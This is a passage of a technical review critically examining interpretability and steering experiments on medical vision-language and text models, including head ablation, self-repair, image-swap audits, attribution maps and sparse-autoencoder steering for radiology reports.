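The abstract describes the harm on clean inputs as negligible, but an appendix reports a measurable loss. On VQA-RAD questions without misleading text, removal lowered accuracy from 100% to 96.4% for Hulu-Med and 96.6% for InternVL. Accuracy started at 100% because of how the researchers chose the questions. Removing random heads instead lowered it more, to 94.9% and 93.7%. The much smaller losses reported in the main results come from questions that contained misleading text. When the misleading sentence came before the question, removal raised Hulu-Med's accuracy by about 30 points, compared with a loss of 3.6 points on clean prompts. On questions like these, removal would raise overall accuracy only if more than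 about one prompt in ten were misleading.

Zhu and colleagues' second experiment used images with the relevant region masked, so the correct answer was "unknown". Removing six other heads raised Hulu-Med's rate of "unknown" answers on SLAKE from 37.9% to 65.2%, but accuracy on intact images fell by 9.3 points. The researchers argue that the two failures have separate mechanisms, partly because the two sets of heads don't overlap. The lack of overlap is weak evidence, because two random sets of 6 and 10 heads out of 1,152 would share no heads about 95% of the time. The difference in depth supports the claim better, since the first set lies mostly in the middle layers and the second in the last few.

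None of these heads represents a clinical finding. The method also worked on text-only models. In Qwen3-4B, it reduced the rate of following misleading text on medical research questions from 53.7% to 3.7%. The selected heads therefore seem to control how much a model relies on a sentence in its prompt. Removing the heads from Hulu-Med reduced the conflict's effect on the answer, but a probe could still detect that the prompt contained a conflict. A second probe became much worse at predicting whether the model would follow the misleading text.

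### Do other heads compensate?

Zhu and colleagues assert that when they set one head to zero, the remaining heads do not compensate. This is correct within a layer, because all heads in a layer read the same input. But heads in later layers read the altered residual stream and can respond to the change.

Researchers have found such responses in text-only language models and call them self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers and found that later layers often compensated for part of the missing effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same after removing single attention heads from models in several families, although the repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Part of the repair needs no backup mechanism, because the model rescales the final activation to a standard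 length before computing the logits. If a removal shortens that activation, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

In *CRAFT*, removing the selected heads caused heads in later layers to attend less to the misleading sentence. This change reinforced the removal rather than compensating for it. A proper test for compensation would compare a head's direct contribution to the logits with how much the logits change when the head is removed. If the change is smaller than the direct contribution, other components have compensated for the difference.

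Self-repair makes a component look less important than it normally is, so it casts doubt on conclusions about the heads that the procedure passed over, but not on the 41-point drops. Suppose two heads each carry the misleading text well enough for the model to follow it. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a scan of single heads gives both a score of zero and selects neither. The "under 1%" is therefore the share of heads whose removal reduced the behaviour, and many more may take part. Similarly, if erasing a pneumothorax direction at one layer leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have a second copy. Erasing it at several layers together, or at the image positions as well, would test for that.

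### The dispute over subspaces

An intervention can also make a representation look more important than it is. Makelov and colleagues constructed a small network in which copying activations along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 had this effect. The network's three hidden numbers are (*x*, 0, *x*) for an input *x*, and its output is twice the second number plus the third.

Erasing that direction is just as misleading. Removing the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (*x*, 0, *x*) into (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*), and the output becomes −*x* + *x* = 0 for every input. The direction appears completely necessary, even though erasing it doesn't change the third number, which is the only one that normally carries the input to the output.

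Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that this also happens in trained networks. One of their examples was GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where it has to complete a sentence with the right name. They concluded that an effect from patching a subspace isn't enough to show that the model normally uses that subspace.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen change in the output. They argued that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion so broadly that the definition also covers explanations most researchers would accept. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

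Wu and colleagues are right that an unused component alone doesn't discredit a direction. Trained networks spread information over many numbers, and later layers will ignore some part of almost any direction. But the small network shows that even a perfect effect can come entirely from a normally inactive path, so the size of an effect can't show whether the model normally uses the direction. Erasing the direction's parts separately can help. In the small network, erasing the first number alone changes nothing, and neither does erasing the second, which is already zero. A large effect that appears only when both are erased together is a warning sign that it may come from a normally inactive path.

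The method used to extract the direction also matters. An activation value that stays constant across films has the same average in both groups, so it contributes nothing to the difference of means, and patching or erasing along that difference doesn't change it. A direction trained to change the output may involve such constant values, because training rewards any direction that changes the output. This is a good reason to prefer the difference of means for a pneumothorax direction, although that method can still pick up chest drains if they are more common in one group.

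### Putting the removed part back

A rescue test restores the component that the investigator erased. If the model stopped answering correctly because it lost specific information, restoring that information should bring the correct answer back. The investigator has to restore the component at a later layer, since restoring it at the same point would undo the erasure.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* includes such a test on Chameleon-7B, a general-purpose multimodal model. The questions were text-only and non-medical, and asked whether a described route leads back to its starting point. The researchers erased the direction between the model's average representations of text and images at layer 5, then added a fixed amount of it at layer 6.

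| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 47.2% |
| Erased at layer 5 | 34.0% |
| Erased at layer 5, added back at layer 6 | 42.0% |
| Erased at layer 20 | 48.0% |
| Erased at layer 20, added back at layer 21 | 45.6% |

The rescue recovered 8.0 of the 13.2 points lost. But adding random directions of the same length instead recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8. The researchers therefore conclude that the loss is partly recoverable, not that recovery depends on this direction. Doubling the amount added reduced accuracy to zero. The model also scored below chance on these yes-or-no questions even before the erasure, and some of the changes may reflect how often it gave a readable answer.

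The erasure itself provides stronger evidence because the researchers controlled for the size of the removal. Activations usually have only a small component along a random direction, so erasing that component removes very little. They therefore scaled each random removal to the same length as the real one. Across the first eight layers, erasing the real direction lowered accuracy on the spatial task by 15.2 points more than on a logic task. For 20 random directions, the average difference was −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6.

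The rescue may have been unspecific because it added the same vector at every token, whereas the erasure had removed a different amount from each. In a radiology model, an investigator could store the component erased from each token of a film showing a pneumothorax, then add it back to the same token a few layers later. A control run would add back the components from a matched normal film instead. If the model depends on the finding's direction, only the film's own components should restore the report of a pneumothorax.

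## Changing the image to check the internal result

Steering can change a model's answer even if no film would. Suppose the model's margin, its "yes" logit minus its "no" logit, is 3 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the projection of the activation onto the pneumothorax direction and the 3 comes from the wording of the question. If *p* is +1 for films with a pneumothorax and −1 for normal films, the margin is 3.5 for the first and 2.5 for the second, so the model answers "yes" to both. Subtracting eight units of the direction from a positive film's activation lowers the margin to −0.5 and changes the answer to "no", so the steering test succeeds even though the model gives every patient the same answer.

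To check the internal result, the investigator changes the image while keeping the model and the question fixed, and sees whether the answer changes accordingly. This test can't locate the finding inside the model, so it complements the internal tests.

### Covering, swapping and editing

The simplest change is to put a black rectangle over the region where a radiologist has marked the finding. If the answer changes, it may have depended on the evidence in that region, or the rectangle itself may have changed it, since ordinary films don't contain one. If the answer stays the same, enough evidence may have remained outside the rectangle, as often happens with diffuse disease such as pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs).

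Covering a region of equal size elsewhere in the image shows how much the rectangle itself disturbs the model. A rectangle in the corner of the film hides little of the body, so it may disturb the model less than one over a lung. A rectangle at the mirrored position in the other lung is a fairer comparison, unless the disease affects both lungs and this rectangle also hides evidence of it.

Swapping in another patient's film avoids artificial rectangles but also changes everything else about the patient. If films with a pneumothorax usually show a chest drain, replacing one of these films with a normal one removes the drain along with the pneumothorax. Removing the image or replacing it with noise mostly shows what the model answers by default.

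Editing the image comes closest to changing the finding alone. A generative model alters part of the film to remove or add the finding, while the patient and the view stay the same. But the edit may leave traces of its own, remove only part of the finding, or erase a drain along with the pneumothorax, and any of these errors can distort the result.

### An audit of nine systems

Lotfinia and colleagues combined covering and swapping in an audit first released in June 2026. They gave nine systems 2,575 yes-or-no decisions about chest films. Six systems were multimodal models, including GPT-5. Two were language models that received only the question. The ninth, a linear classifier on features from the image encoder RAD-DINO, received only the film.

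Lotfinia and colleagues measured how often a correct answer changed when they covered the marked region, and how often it stayed the same when they covered a different region or, in a separate test, substituted another patient's film with the same label. These measures have to be read together. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 40% of its correct answers when the marked region was covered, the highest rate of any system, but it changed 44% when an irrelevant region was covered. Both figures come from only 25 cases. They classed this model as unstable and found that three systems ignored the image and five used it, including GPT-5.

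Swapping in a different film with the same label cannot distinguish a model that reads every film perfectly from one that ignores the image, because both keep all their answers. The first version nevertheless counted a correct answer as dependent on the image only if it changed after the swap, as 18% to 25% did.

The revised audit fixes this by adding a swap for a film with the opposite label. A perfect reader would change none of its correct answers after the first swap and all of them after the second. Lotfinia and colleagues also dropped GPT-5, leaving eight systems with open weights, and used 2,548 questions. Of these, 452 concern a finding radiologists marked on the film, 1,400 use labels taken from reports, and 696 ask whether a sentence from a report, often with an inserted error, describes the film. The table gives the percentage of each system's correct answers that changed. The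 second column uses the mirrored position where possible.

| System | Marked region covered | Equal region covered | Same-label swap | Opposite-label swap | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 | 22.3 | 53.6 | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 | 25.7 | 48.4 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 | 23.9 | 53.5 | Uses image |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 6.3 | 2.8 | 17.7 | 59.5 | Uses image |
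| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 40.0 | 48.0 | 13.6 | 15.0 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |
| MedGemma-27B (text only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |

A system counts as using the image if the opposite-label swap changes reliably more answers than the same-label swap, and as ignoring it if neither swap changes any correct answer. Any other system is classed as unstable. The eight systems fall into the same categories as in June, and do so again on films from CheXpert. LLaVA-Med receives the film but answers "yes" to every question, which makes it the real counterpart of the model in the opening example.

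If a model's answer stays the same when the marked region is covered, that doesn't prove the model ignores the image. RAD-DINO takes only the image as input, yet covering the marked region changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. The same test changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of another's. Poorly placed regions partly explain these results. Two radiologists checked 120 of the regions and judged that only 58 and 47, respectively, covered the main location of the finding.

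The swap test measures accuracy on a balanced set of new films, because the difference between the two swap columns equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement films. A model that relies heavily on the image but misreads it would therefore score near zero. Mistral's answers do change with the film, but not in line with the label. The replacement films were matched only on the label, so a model that detected drains could appear to detect pneumothoraces. Restricting the comparison to films with the same view left the categories unchanged but didn't control for devices such as drains.

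### Differences between findings

A model's overall result is weak evidence about any one finding. Swapping in an image with the opposite label changed 67% to 92% of correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation in the four models that use the image, but only 2% to 6% on atelectasis in three of them. An investigator who traces 41 findings would therefore need an image test for each.

Oedema shows how the choice of control can mislead. Covering the marked region changed 69.7% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers on oedema, its highest rate for any finding. But covering the comparison region also changed between a third and just over half of the oedema answers from the multimodal image users. Oedema usually affects both lungs, so the comparison region probably contained evidence of oedema too.

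Covering the marked region changed 72% of Gemma's correct answers on posteroanterior films but only 21% on anteroposterior films, the usual view for sicker patients. Lotfinia and colleagues did not adjust for the different mix of findings in the two views, so the gap doesn't show that Gemma relies less on the image when patients are sicker.

### What accuracy and missing images conceal

The text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on all the questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med at 47.9% and Mistral at 46.6%. Neither lead reflects skill at reading films. MedGemma answered "yes" to 93% of the questions about whether a finding is present, and "yes" was correct for about 60% of them, while Mistral answered "yes" to only 8%. LLaVA-Med did slightly better than MedGemma on those questions but fell behind on the questions about report sentences, because it also answered "yes" to sentences with errors.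 On questions that require the film, Gemma beat the text-only MedGemma by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

Removing the film and measuring the drop in accuracy is a poor substitute for a swap. When Lotfinia and colleagues showed random noise or a photograph of a cat to the multimodal models that use the image, every answer those models gave about a finding was "no", so their accuracy equalled the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct. On a dataset of mostly normal films, removing the image might therefore lower accuracy only slightly, even for a model that normally depends on it.

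The revision also reversed a result about confidence. In the first version, correct answers that changed when the marked region was covered had much higher confidence than other correct answers, 97.5 against 45.6 for Gemma. In the revision, the answers that changed had slightly lower confidence, 97.9 against 99.7. The first version seems to have used the probability of "yes" even when the model answered "no". That would explain why the mean of 45.6 had a standard deviation of 47.9, since mixing values near 0 with values near 100 produces a large spread. High confidence therefore does not indicate that an answer depends on the marked region.

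The comparison with radiologists also changed. The first version used 80 films that all showed the finding, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. It reported that the text-only MedGemma was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist on those films. On 200 films, half of which showed the finding, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

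### Testing attribution maps against edited films

An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to an answer. Researchers often judge the map by how much it overlaps a radiologist's marking, but the model may have based its answer on something else. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore kept only cases in which editing the X-ray had shown that the marked region affected the model's answer.

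Six open models answered questions of the form "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?", based on annotated findings from three chest X-ray datasets. A case passed only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when the image-editing model RadEdit repainted the marked region without the finding, and kept its original answer when RadEdit repainted the area outside that region.

The second filter tests whether the finding in the region is necessary for the answer. The third guards against models that react to any edit, but it can't detect a side effect inside the marked region. If RadEdit removes a drain that crosses a pneumothorax, the case can pass all three filters even though the model was responding to the drain.

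Only 2.3% of cases passed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.9% for Lingshu-7B, its medical adaptation, when the models answered directly. Some cases were lost to wrong answers and failed edits, so these figures don't measure how often the models rely on the right region. They do mean that a localisation score over all films mostly covers cases where nobody has shown that the marked region decided the answer.

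Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 existing attribution methods on 1,880 cases with direct answers. They scored each method by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted and marked regions divided by the total area the two regions cover. The table shows the scores, in per cent, for four of these methods and for the team's own method, MedFocus.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
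|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| GradCAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention has the best score of the existing methods on two datasets, but because it highlights too much of the image. Its highlighted areas contained practically all of the marked regions, but only 39%, 8% and 23% of the highlighted area lay inside them. A box around nearly the whole film would score about the same. Tuning the cut-off for what counts as highlighted helped three of the other methods, but the best of them reached 26.4% across the datasets, compared with 37.9% for MedFocus.

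MedFocus blacks out named anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the heart, and picks the region or group of regions whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's original answer. This is itself an image intervention, so MedFocus has an advantage on cases selected by an image intervention. It also takes its list of anatomical regions from ImaGenome, the dataset on which it does best. On VinDr-CXR, it beats plain occlusion, which covers patches of the image in turn, by little more than one point.

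Xiong and colleagues also conclude that writing out its reasoning makes a model rely more consistently on anatomical evidence. Their evidence is that MedFocus then finds a relevant region more often. But MedFocus adds up the drops in log-probability over every token of the answer and reports a relevant region once the total exceeds about 0.29. A 100-token answer would pass this threshold with an average drop of only 0.003 per token, so longer answers could pass more easily even if the model relied on the image no more than before.

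### The localisation figures for Harrison.Rad 1.5

Mall and colleagues report that Harrison.Rad 1.5 had a localisation hit rate of 90.2% and an answer accuracy of 61.2% on MS-CXR, the dataset of marked findings that Lotfinia and colleagues also used. The hit rate measures where the attribution falls, not what the answer depended on, as the gap between the two figures illustrates. If both figures cover the same cases, at least 29% of cases (90.2 − 61.2) combined a hit with a wrong answer, and these make up at least about three-quarters of the wrong answers.

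When the attribution highlights the finding but the answer is wrong, the model may have located the finding and failed to use it, or the attribution may highlight conspicuous areas whatever the answer. The hit rate can't distinguish these explanations or show that correct answers depended on the highlighted region. A method can also cover the marked region nearly every time by highlighting too much, as gradient-weighted attention does. Masking or editing the region on films that Harrison.Rad 1.5 reads correctly, with an equal change elsewhere as a control, would directly test whether its answers depend on that region.

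### From a concept direction to an edited image

Janizek and colleagues' method, Visual Concept Ranking, uses concept directions inside a model to suggest what the model relies on. The investigator then changes images to test the suggestion. They chose skin lesions because adding worked examples to the prompt had improved commercial models' predictions for patients with darker skin but worsened them for patients with lighter skin. OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an open model whose activations they could study, behaved similarly.

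To decide which of about 20,000 words matter, Janizek and colleagues repeat the procedure on resampled sets of images and run a t-test on the resulting scores, corrected for the number of concepts. This makes the list of words look more certain than it is, because the standard error shrinks as the number of resamplings grows, and a tiny effect can become significant without any new images. They use the list as a source of hypotheses, which is the best way to treat it.

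One study used synthetic images to test how well an internal score predicts the effect of changing an image. It trained a model to rely to different degrees on features such as colour and shape, then changed each feature in the images and compared the effect on the output with the internal score. The overall correlation was 0.53, so the scores accounted for about 28% of the variation in the measured effects. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for all six pairs of features that did not involve position.

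The "tattoo" and "purpura" concepts reflected surgical ink. Adding ink to images tested whether it changes the answer, and this test did not rely on the concepts' names or directions. To find out whether ink acts through the "tattoo" direction, an investigator would also have to check that the added ink moves the activation along that direction, and that cancelling this movement inside the model cancels the effect on the answer.

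### Reading the two results together

For a finding such as pneumothorax, the steering test and the image test have four possible combinations of results. The table assumes that each effect is larger than its control. The control for steering is a random direction of equal length, and the control for the image test is an equal edit elsewhere in the image.

| | Editing the finding changes the answer | Editing the finding does not change the answer |
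|---|---|---|
| Steering changes the answer | The model responds to the finding in the film, possibly through this direction | The direction can influence the answer, but the model may ordinarily answer from the question's wording |
| Steering does not change the answer | The model responds to the finding through another direction, layer or token position | Neither test provides evidence that the model uses the finding |

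Both tests need the same outcome measure. In the opening example, replacing a normal film with a positive one raises the margin by 1 without changing the answer. An investigator who measured steering by the logits and the film's effect by the written answer would place the model in the top right cell, even though its margin responds to both. A steering dose far larger than the natural gap between positive and negative films can also put a model in that cell, because changing the film then cannot match the vector's effect.

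A result in the bottom left cell usually means more steering tests are needed, since the layer may be wrong or the direction may separate the films without being the one the model uses. The bottom right cell is the least informative because redundant evidence can make both tests miss a real dependence. For example, the editor may remove a pneumothorax but leave a drain that the model also associates with it. Swapping the film for one with neither would change the answer, but it wouldn't show which of the two the model had been using.

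Even a result in the top left cell doesn't show that the two effects share a pathway, because the edit could act through one representation and steering through another. To test this, the investigator can edit the pneumothorax out of a film, then patch only the component along the pneumothorax direction from the model's run on the original film into its run on the edited film. If the "yes" returns, that component is enough to restore the answer that the edit removed. The reverse patch, from the edited film into the original, tests whether the component is necessary for the "yes".

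## When a decodable finding does not help correct the answer

A model can use a finding and still answer wrongly, and steering it along the finding's direction may not correct the answer. Suppose the model's yes-no margin for pneumothorax is *p* + 3*q*, where *p* is +1 if the film shows a pneumothorax and −1 if it doesn't, and *q* is +1 if it shows a chest drain and −1 if it doesn't. The model uses the finding, because changing *p* from −1 to +1 raises the margin by 2. However, a film with a pneumothorax and no drain has a margin of −2, so the model misses the pneumothorax. A film with a drain and no pneumothorax has a margin of +2, so the model wrongly reports one.

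Steering adds the same vector to every film's representation, which in this example adds the same amount to every margin. Adding 3 corrects the missed pneumothorax but not the false report, and subtracting 3 does the opposite. No fixed amount corrects both, because the film with the pneumothorax has the lower margin. Multiplying *p* by 4 would correct both, but the amount added would then depend on the film.

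Steering can also correct answers in a model that doesn't use the finding. If a model answers "no" to every film, a strong enough push towards "yes" corrects every missed pneumothorax and turns every normal film into a false alarm. In the pneumonia test by Farina and colleagues, choosing a better threshold for MedGemma worked as well as steering it. A test of whether steering corrects answers must therefore also count the answers it makes wrong, including false alarms.

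### Four interventions on missed hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct the answers of text-only models that triage patient messages. Of the 400 short messages used, physicians had judged 144 to contain a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The models wrote free-text replies, and software searched these for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). However, a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982.

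They then tried four interventions. One used Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can set by hand. The other three used Qwen. In one, they fixed the 20 sparse autoencoder features most associated with hazards at their average level for hazards Qwen had caught. In the other two, they steered at layers 22 and 23 along the direction from the mean activation for missed hazards to the mean for caught ones. The table includes their random controls.

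| Model and intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, random features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steered at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steered at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
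| Qwen, random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The best intervention left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen has near-perfect internal knowledge of the hazards, but that steering may be fundamentally unable to close the 53-percentage-point gap between that knowledge and the model's behaviour.

### How large the gap is

The 53-point gap comes from subtracting a sensitivity of 45% from an AUC of 98%, but the two aren't directly comparable because AUC summarises the ranking over all thresholds and sensitivity depends on a single threshold. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison, with the probe right on 96% of the messages and Qwen on 70%, a gap of 26 points.

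Much of that may be an artefact of the phrase search. Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the software didn't count. With a refined list of phrases, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards probably had an acceptable reply. Basu and colleagues argue that the problem affects steered and unsteered replies equally and so doesn't bias the comparison. But no intervention can correct a reply that was already acceptable, and the software would count a mere change of wording from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor" as a correction.

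The source of the messages also confounds the probe's score. A physician wrote half of the messages for the study, and 66% of those contain a hazard, compared with 6% of the other half, which are real messages from Medicaid patients. A classifier given only each message's source would reach an AUC of 0.83. Source can't explain the whole score, because even if every ranking error fell among the physician-written messages, the probe's AUC within that half would still be about 0.92. Among the real messages, its AUC could be as low as 0.70, because they include only 12 hazards and contribute few of the pairs that make up the overall score.

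The probe also reached 0.96 at the first layer. Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the words of the message, and at the first layer that average mostly reflects which words appear. The probe may therefore be detecting only that hazardous messages contain different words from harmless ones. If so, its success is little evidence that Qwen has computed whether a message is hazardous, and the model may contain no finished judgement for steering to bring out.

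### What the interventions tested

The sparse autoencoder result is the hardest to interpret. Basu and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 14 with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction and report that no output changed, with either real or random features. They suggest that later layers compensated. But a reconstruction is never exact, and the error alone usually has some effect. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, a radiology model's reports deteriorated sharply when reconstructions were blended into its activations and made up a quarter of the mixture. A complete replacement that changes nothing is what one would expect if the edit never reached the model.

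A positive control could have shown whether the code was at fault. For example, multiplying the edited features by a thousand should turn the replies into nonsense if the code works. Basu and colleagues report no such check, so the zeros are not evidence about steering.

Chance can also explain the Steerling result. Steerling flagged 35% of the hazardous messages and 30% of the harmless ones, so it could hardly tell them apart, and it sampled its replies at random. It caught 36% of the hazards among the written messages. A model that flagged messages at random at that rate would, on a second run, catch 36% of the hazards it had missed and miss 64% of those it had caught. Setting random concepts to zero gave similar figures, 31% and 62%. The best result with hazard concepts came from suppressing them, which should have made the model miss more hazards.

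The two steering interventions on Qwen are nearly the same experiment because they apply the same formula at neighbouring layers. At α = 5, they produced similar net gains, 11 at layer 22 and 10 at layer 23. Neither intervention steered along the direction that separates hazardous from harmless messages. The layer-23 steering direction had a cosine of only 0.50 with that direction, so these interventions mostly didn't test the information that the probe had decoded.

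Basu and colleagues' gains from steering may be real, since a random direction at α = 5 made the results worse. But they ran no random control at α = 10 because their computing budget ran out, and they give no false-alarm counts for the steered runs. If steering made Qwen recommend a doctor more often for every message, it would correct misses and lose few of the hazards Qwen already caught, which matches the results, but Qwen would be no better at distinguishing hazards from harmless messages. They also computed the directions from the same 144 hazards they then tried to correct, which favours the method. The study therefore doesn't settle whether steering can correct these answers.

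### Overthinking in medical questions

Liu's experiments give a more informative null result. They use Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose text model, on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Liu had the model answer each training question ten times. If at least six answers were right, Liu classed any wrong answers longer than 200 tokens as "overthinking". The term describes this pattern and isn't meant to explain it.

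A probe on the last token of a wrong answer distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other failure". The abstract reports the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, but the main text gives a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. The probe identified only 34% of the overthinking cases. The signal was real but weak, so steering had less information to use than it would with a probe score near 1.

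Liu tested 29 versions of steering on the 1,273 test questions. They used directions from means or from probes, one layer or several, and a single direction or a small subspace. None reliably improved accuracy. The changes ranged from +1.8 to −12.1 points, and seven versions significantly lowered accuracy, although the abstract describes all the effects as close to zero. Steering along the component shared by all types of failure caused the largest drop.

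A net effect near zero can hide many changes. One version of steering, aimed at specific failures, lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, yet it corrected about 142 of the wrong answers (32%) and spoiled about 144 of the right ones (17%). Some of this is random variation, since accuracy without steering also ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. But in three versions that Liu examined closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, so it was strong enough to affect the model but didn't move answers towards the correct option overall.

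Timing may be part of the reason steering did not help. Before the model starts its answer, a probe detects overthinking only 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal develops while the model writes, so steering has to act before most of it exists. On 300 questions, Liu also tested versions that steered only when a probe classified the partial answer as going wrong. None of these helped significantly either. The probe had been trained on finished answers, and it gave a low score to 93% of the intermediate tokens.

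### Erasing the direction

Erasing the overthinking direction at layer 16 corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while erasing each of ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and lowered it by 2.0 points in the worst case. The model therefore seems to depend on something along the overthinking direction, even though pushing along it doesn't help. The comparison is not quite fair, because Liu did not scale the random removals to match the size of the real one.

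Liu leaves two explanations open. The direction may mix the overthinking signal with other information that the model needs, so that erasing one removes both. Alternatively, the direction may itself be part of correct reasoning. Adding more of it didn't help, however, so under this explanation the right amount would have to differ between questions. A more selective erasure might distinguish the two explanations, because it should do less harm if the first is correct. Liu tried one that accounts for the spread of the activations, and the loss was 2.1 points instead of 3.6, a difference too small to show which explanation is correct.

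Liu checked the code by using it to steer the same model along a refusal direction, computed from harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. On 50 borderline requests, refusals rose from 4 to 9 at the best setting, and steering away from refusal had no clear effect. In seven cases the model refused more when steered towards refusal than when steered away from it, and the opposite never happened. The effect is modest, but it shows that the code changes the model's behaviour in the intended direction. Refusal is also easier to steer than exam answers, because the model usually starts refusing in the first few words, while an exam question requires a long chain of correct steps.

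Liu suggests a measure that might predict which directions can be used for steering. It is the share of a direction's squared length that is perpendicular to the average of the failure directions. This share was 0.999 for refusal and 0.119 for overthinking. But a high score isn't enough to make a direction useful. A random direction would also score close to 1, because it would overlap very little with any particular average, and steering along it would usually achieve nothing.

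Only the intervention that adapted to each activation improved accuracy. Liu trained a small non-linear network to move the activations of overthinking answers towards the average for correct ones, then applied it at layer 16. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%, with 140 wrong answers corrected and 104 correct answers made wrong (*p* = 0.025). This fits the idea that making the same change to every activation is too crude. The result needs replication because the gain of 2.8 points is smaller than the spread between unsteered runs.

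### Steering that improved radiology reports

*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* reports more success with models that write chest X-ray reports. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. At each of four layers, they kept about 500 features whose activity differed most between poor and good reports. They then set each feature to zero in turn on 100 films and measured how the number of errors changed. They listed features to suppress if removing them reduced errors, and to amplify if removing them increased errors.

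This procedure selects features by their effect on the report, whereas Basu and colleagues and Liu mostly started from differences between groups of activations. The edit also avoids the reconstruction problem, because the researchers reconstruct the activation with and without the edited features and add only the difference to the original activation. They chose the strength and number of features on separate films, then ran the test once on 3,314 films from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset. GREEN, the automatic measure of errors in reports, rose in all three models.

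| Model | GREEN, unsteered | GREEN, steered | Average of four measures, unsteered | Average of four measures, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 27.7 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 33.2 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 28.5 | 31.4 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| CheXOne | 22.3 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 29.2 |

The last two columns show a weighted average of GREEN and three other automatic measures. The gains are statistically clear but small, and RadVLM's came with more errors in total. The next table counts the significant errors in RadVLM's reports on MIMIC-CXR and on IU-Xray, an Indiana University dataset on which the researchers used the same settings without further tuning.

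| RadVLM error | MIMIC-CXR, unsteered | MIMIC-CXR, steered | IU-Xray, unsteered | IU-Xray, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | 6,498 | 5,648 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | 2,140 | 2,363 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | 203 | 279 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | 310 | 245 |
| All significant errors | 15,379 | 16,014 | 9,565 | 8,852 |

GREEN can rise while errors increase because recovering a missing finding both adds a correct finding and removes an error. The score is the number of correctly reported findings divided by that number plus the number of errors. A report with 3 correct findings and 7 errors scores 0.30. If steering recovers one missing finding and adds two false ones, the report has 4 correct findings and 8 errors, and the score rises to 0.33. On MIMIC-CXR, steering added about one false finding for every three reports and recovered one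 missing finding for every five, a tradeoff that a hospital might well reject. The tradeoff was much better on IU-Xray, with 850 fewer missing findings and 223 more false ones.

The researchers interpret the extra false findings as a side effect of more complete reporting. The text around the features partly supports this. The amplified features respond to habits such as listing old rib fractures or going through the lungs, heart and bones in order, and the suppressed ones often respond to stock phrases. But a model that mentions more findings will recover some missed ones by chance, regardless of what the image shows. RadVLM omitted more findings than it invented, so making it report more in general could raise its score, as a lower threshold for reporting would.

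The main results compare steered models with unsteered ones. Editing an equal number of random features, or adding the most common findings to every report, would show how much of the gain is specific to the chosen features. Running the steered model on another patient's film would show whether the recovered findings depend on the image.

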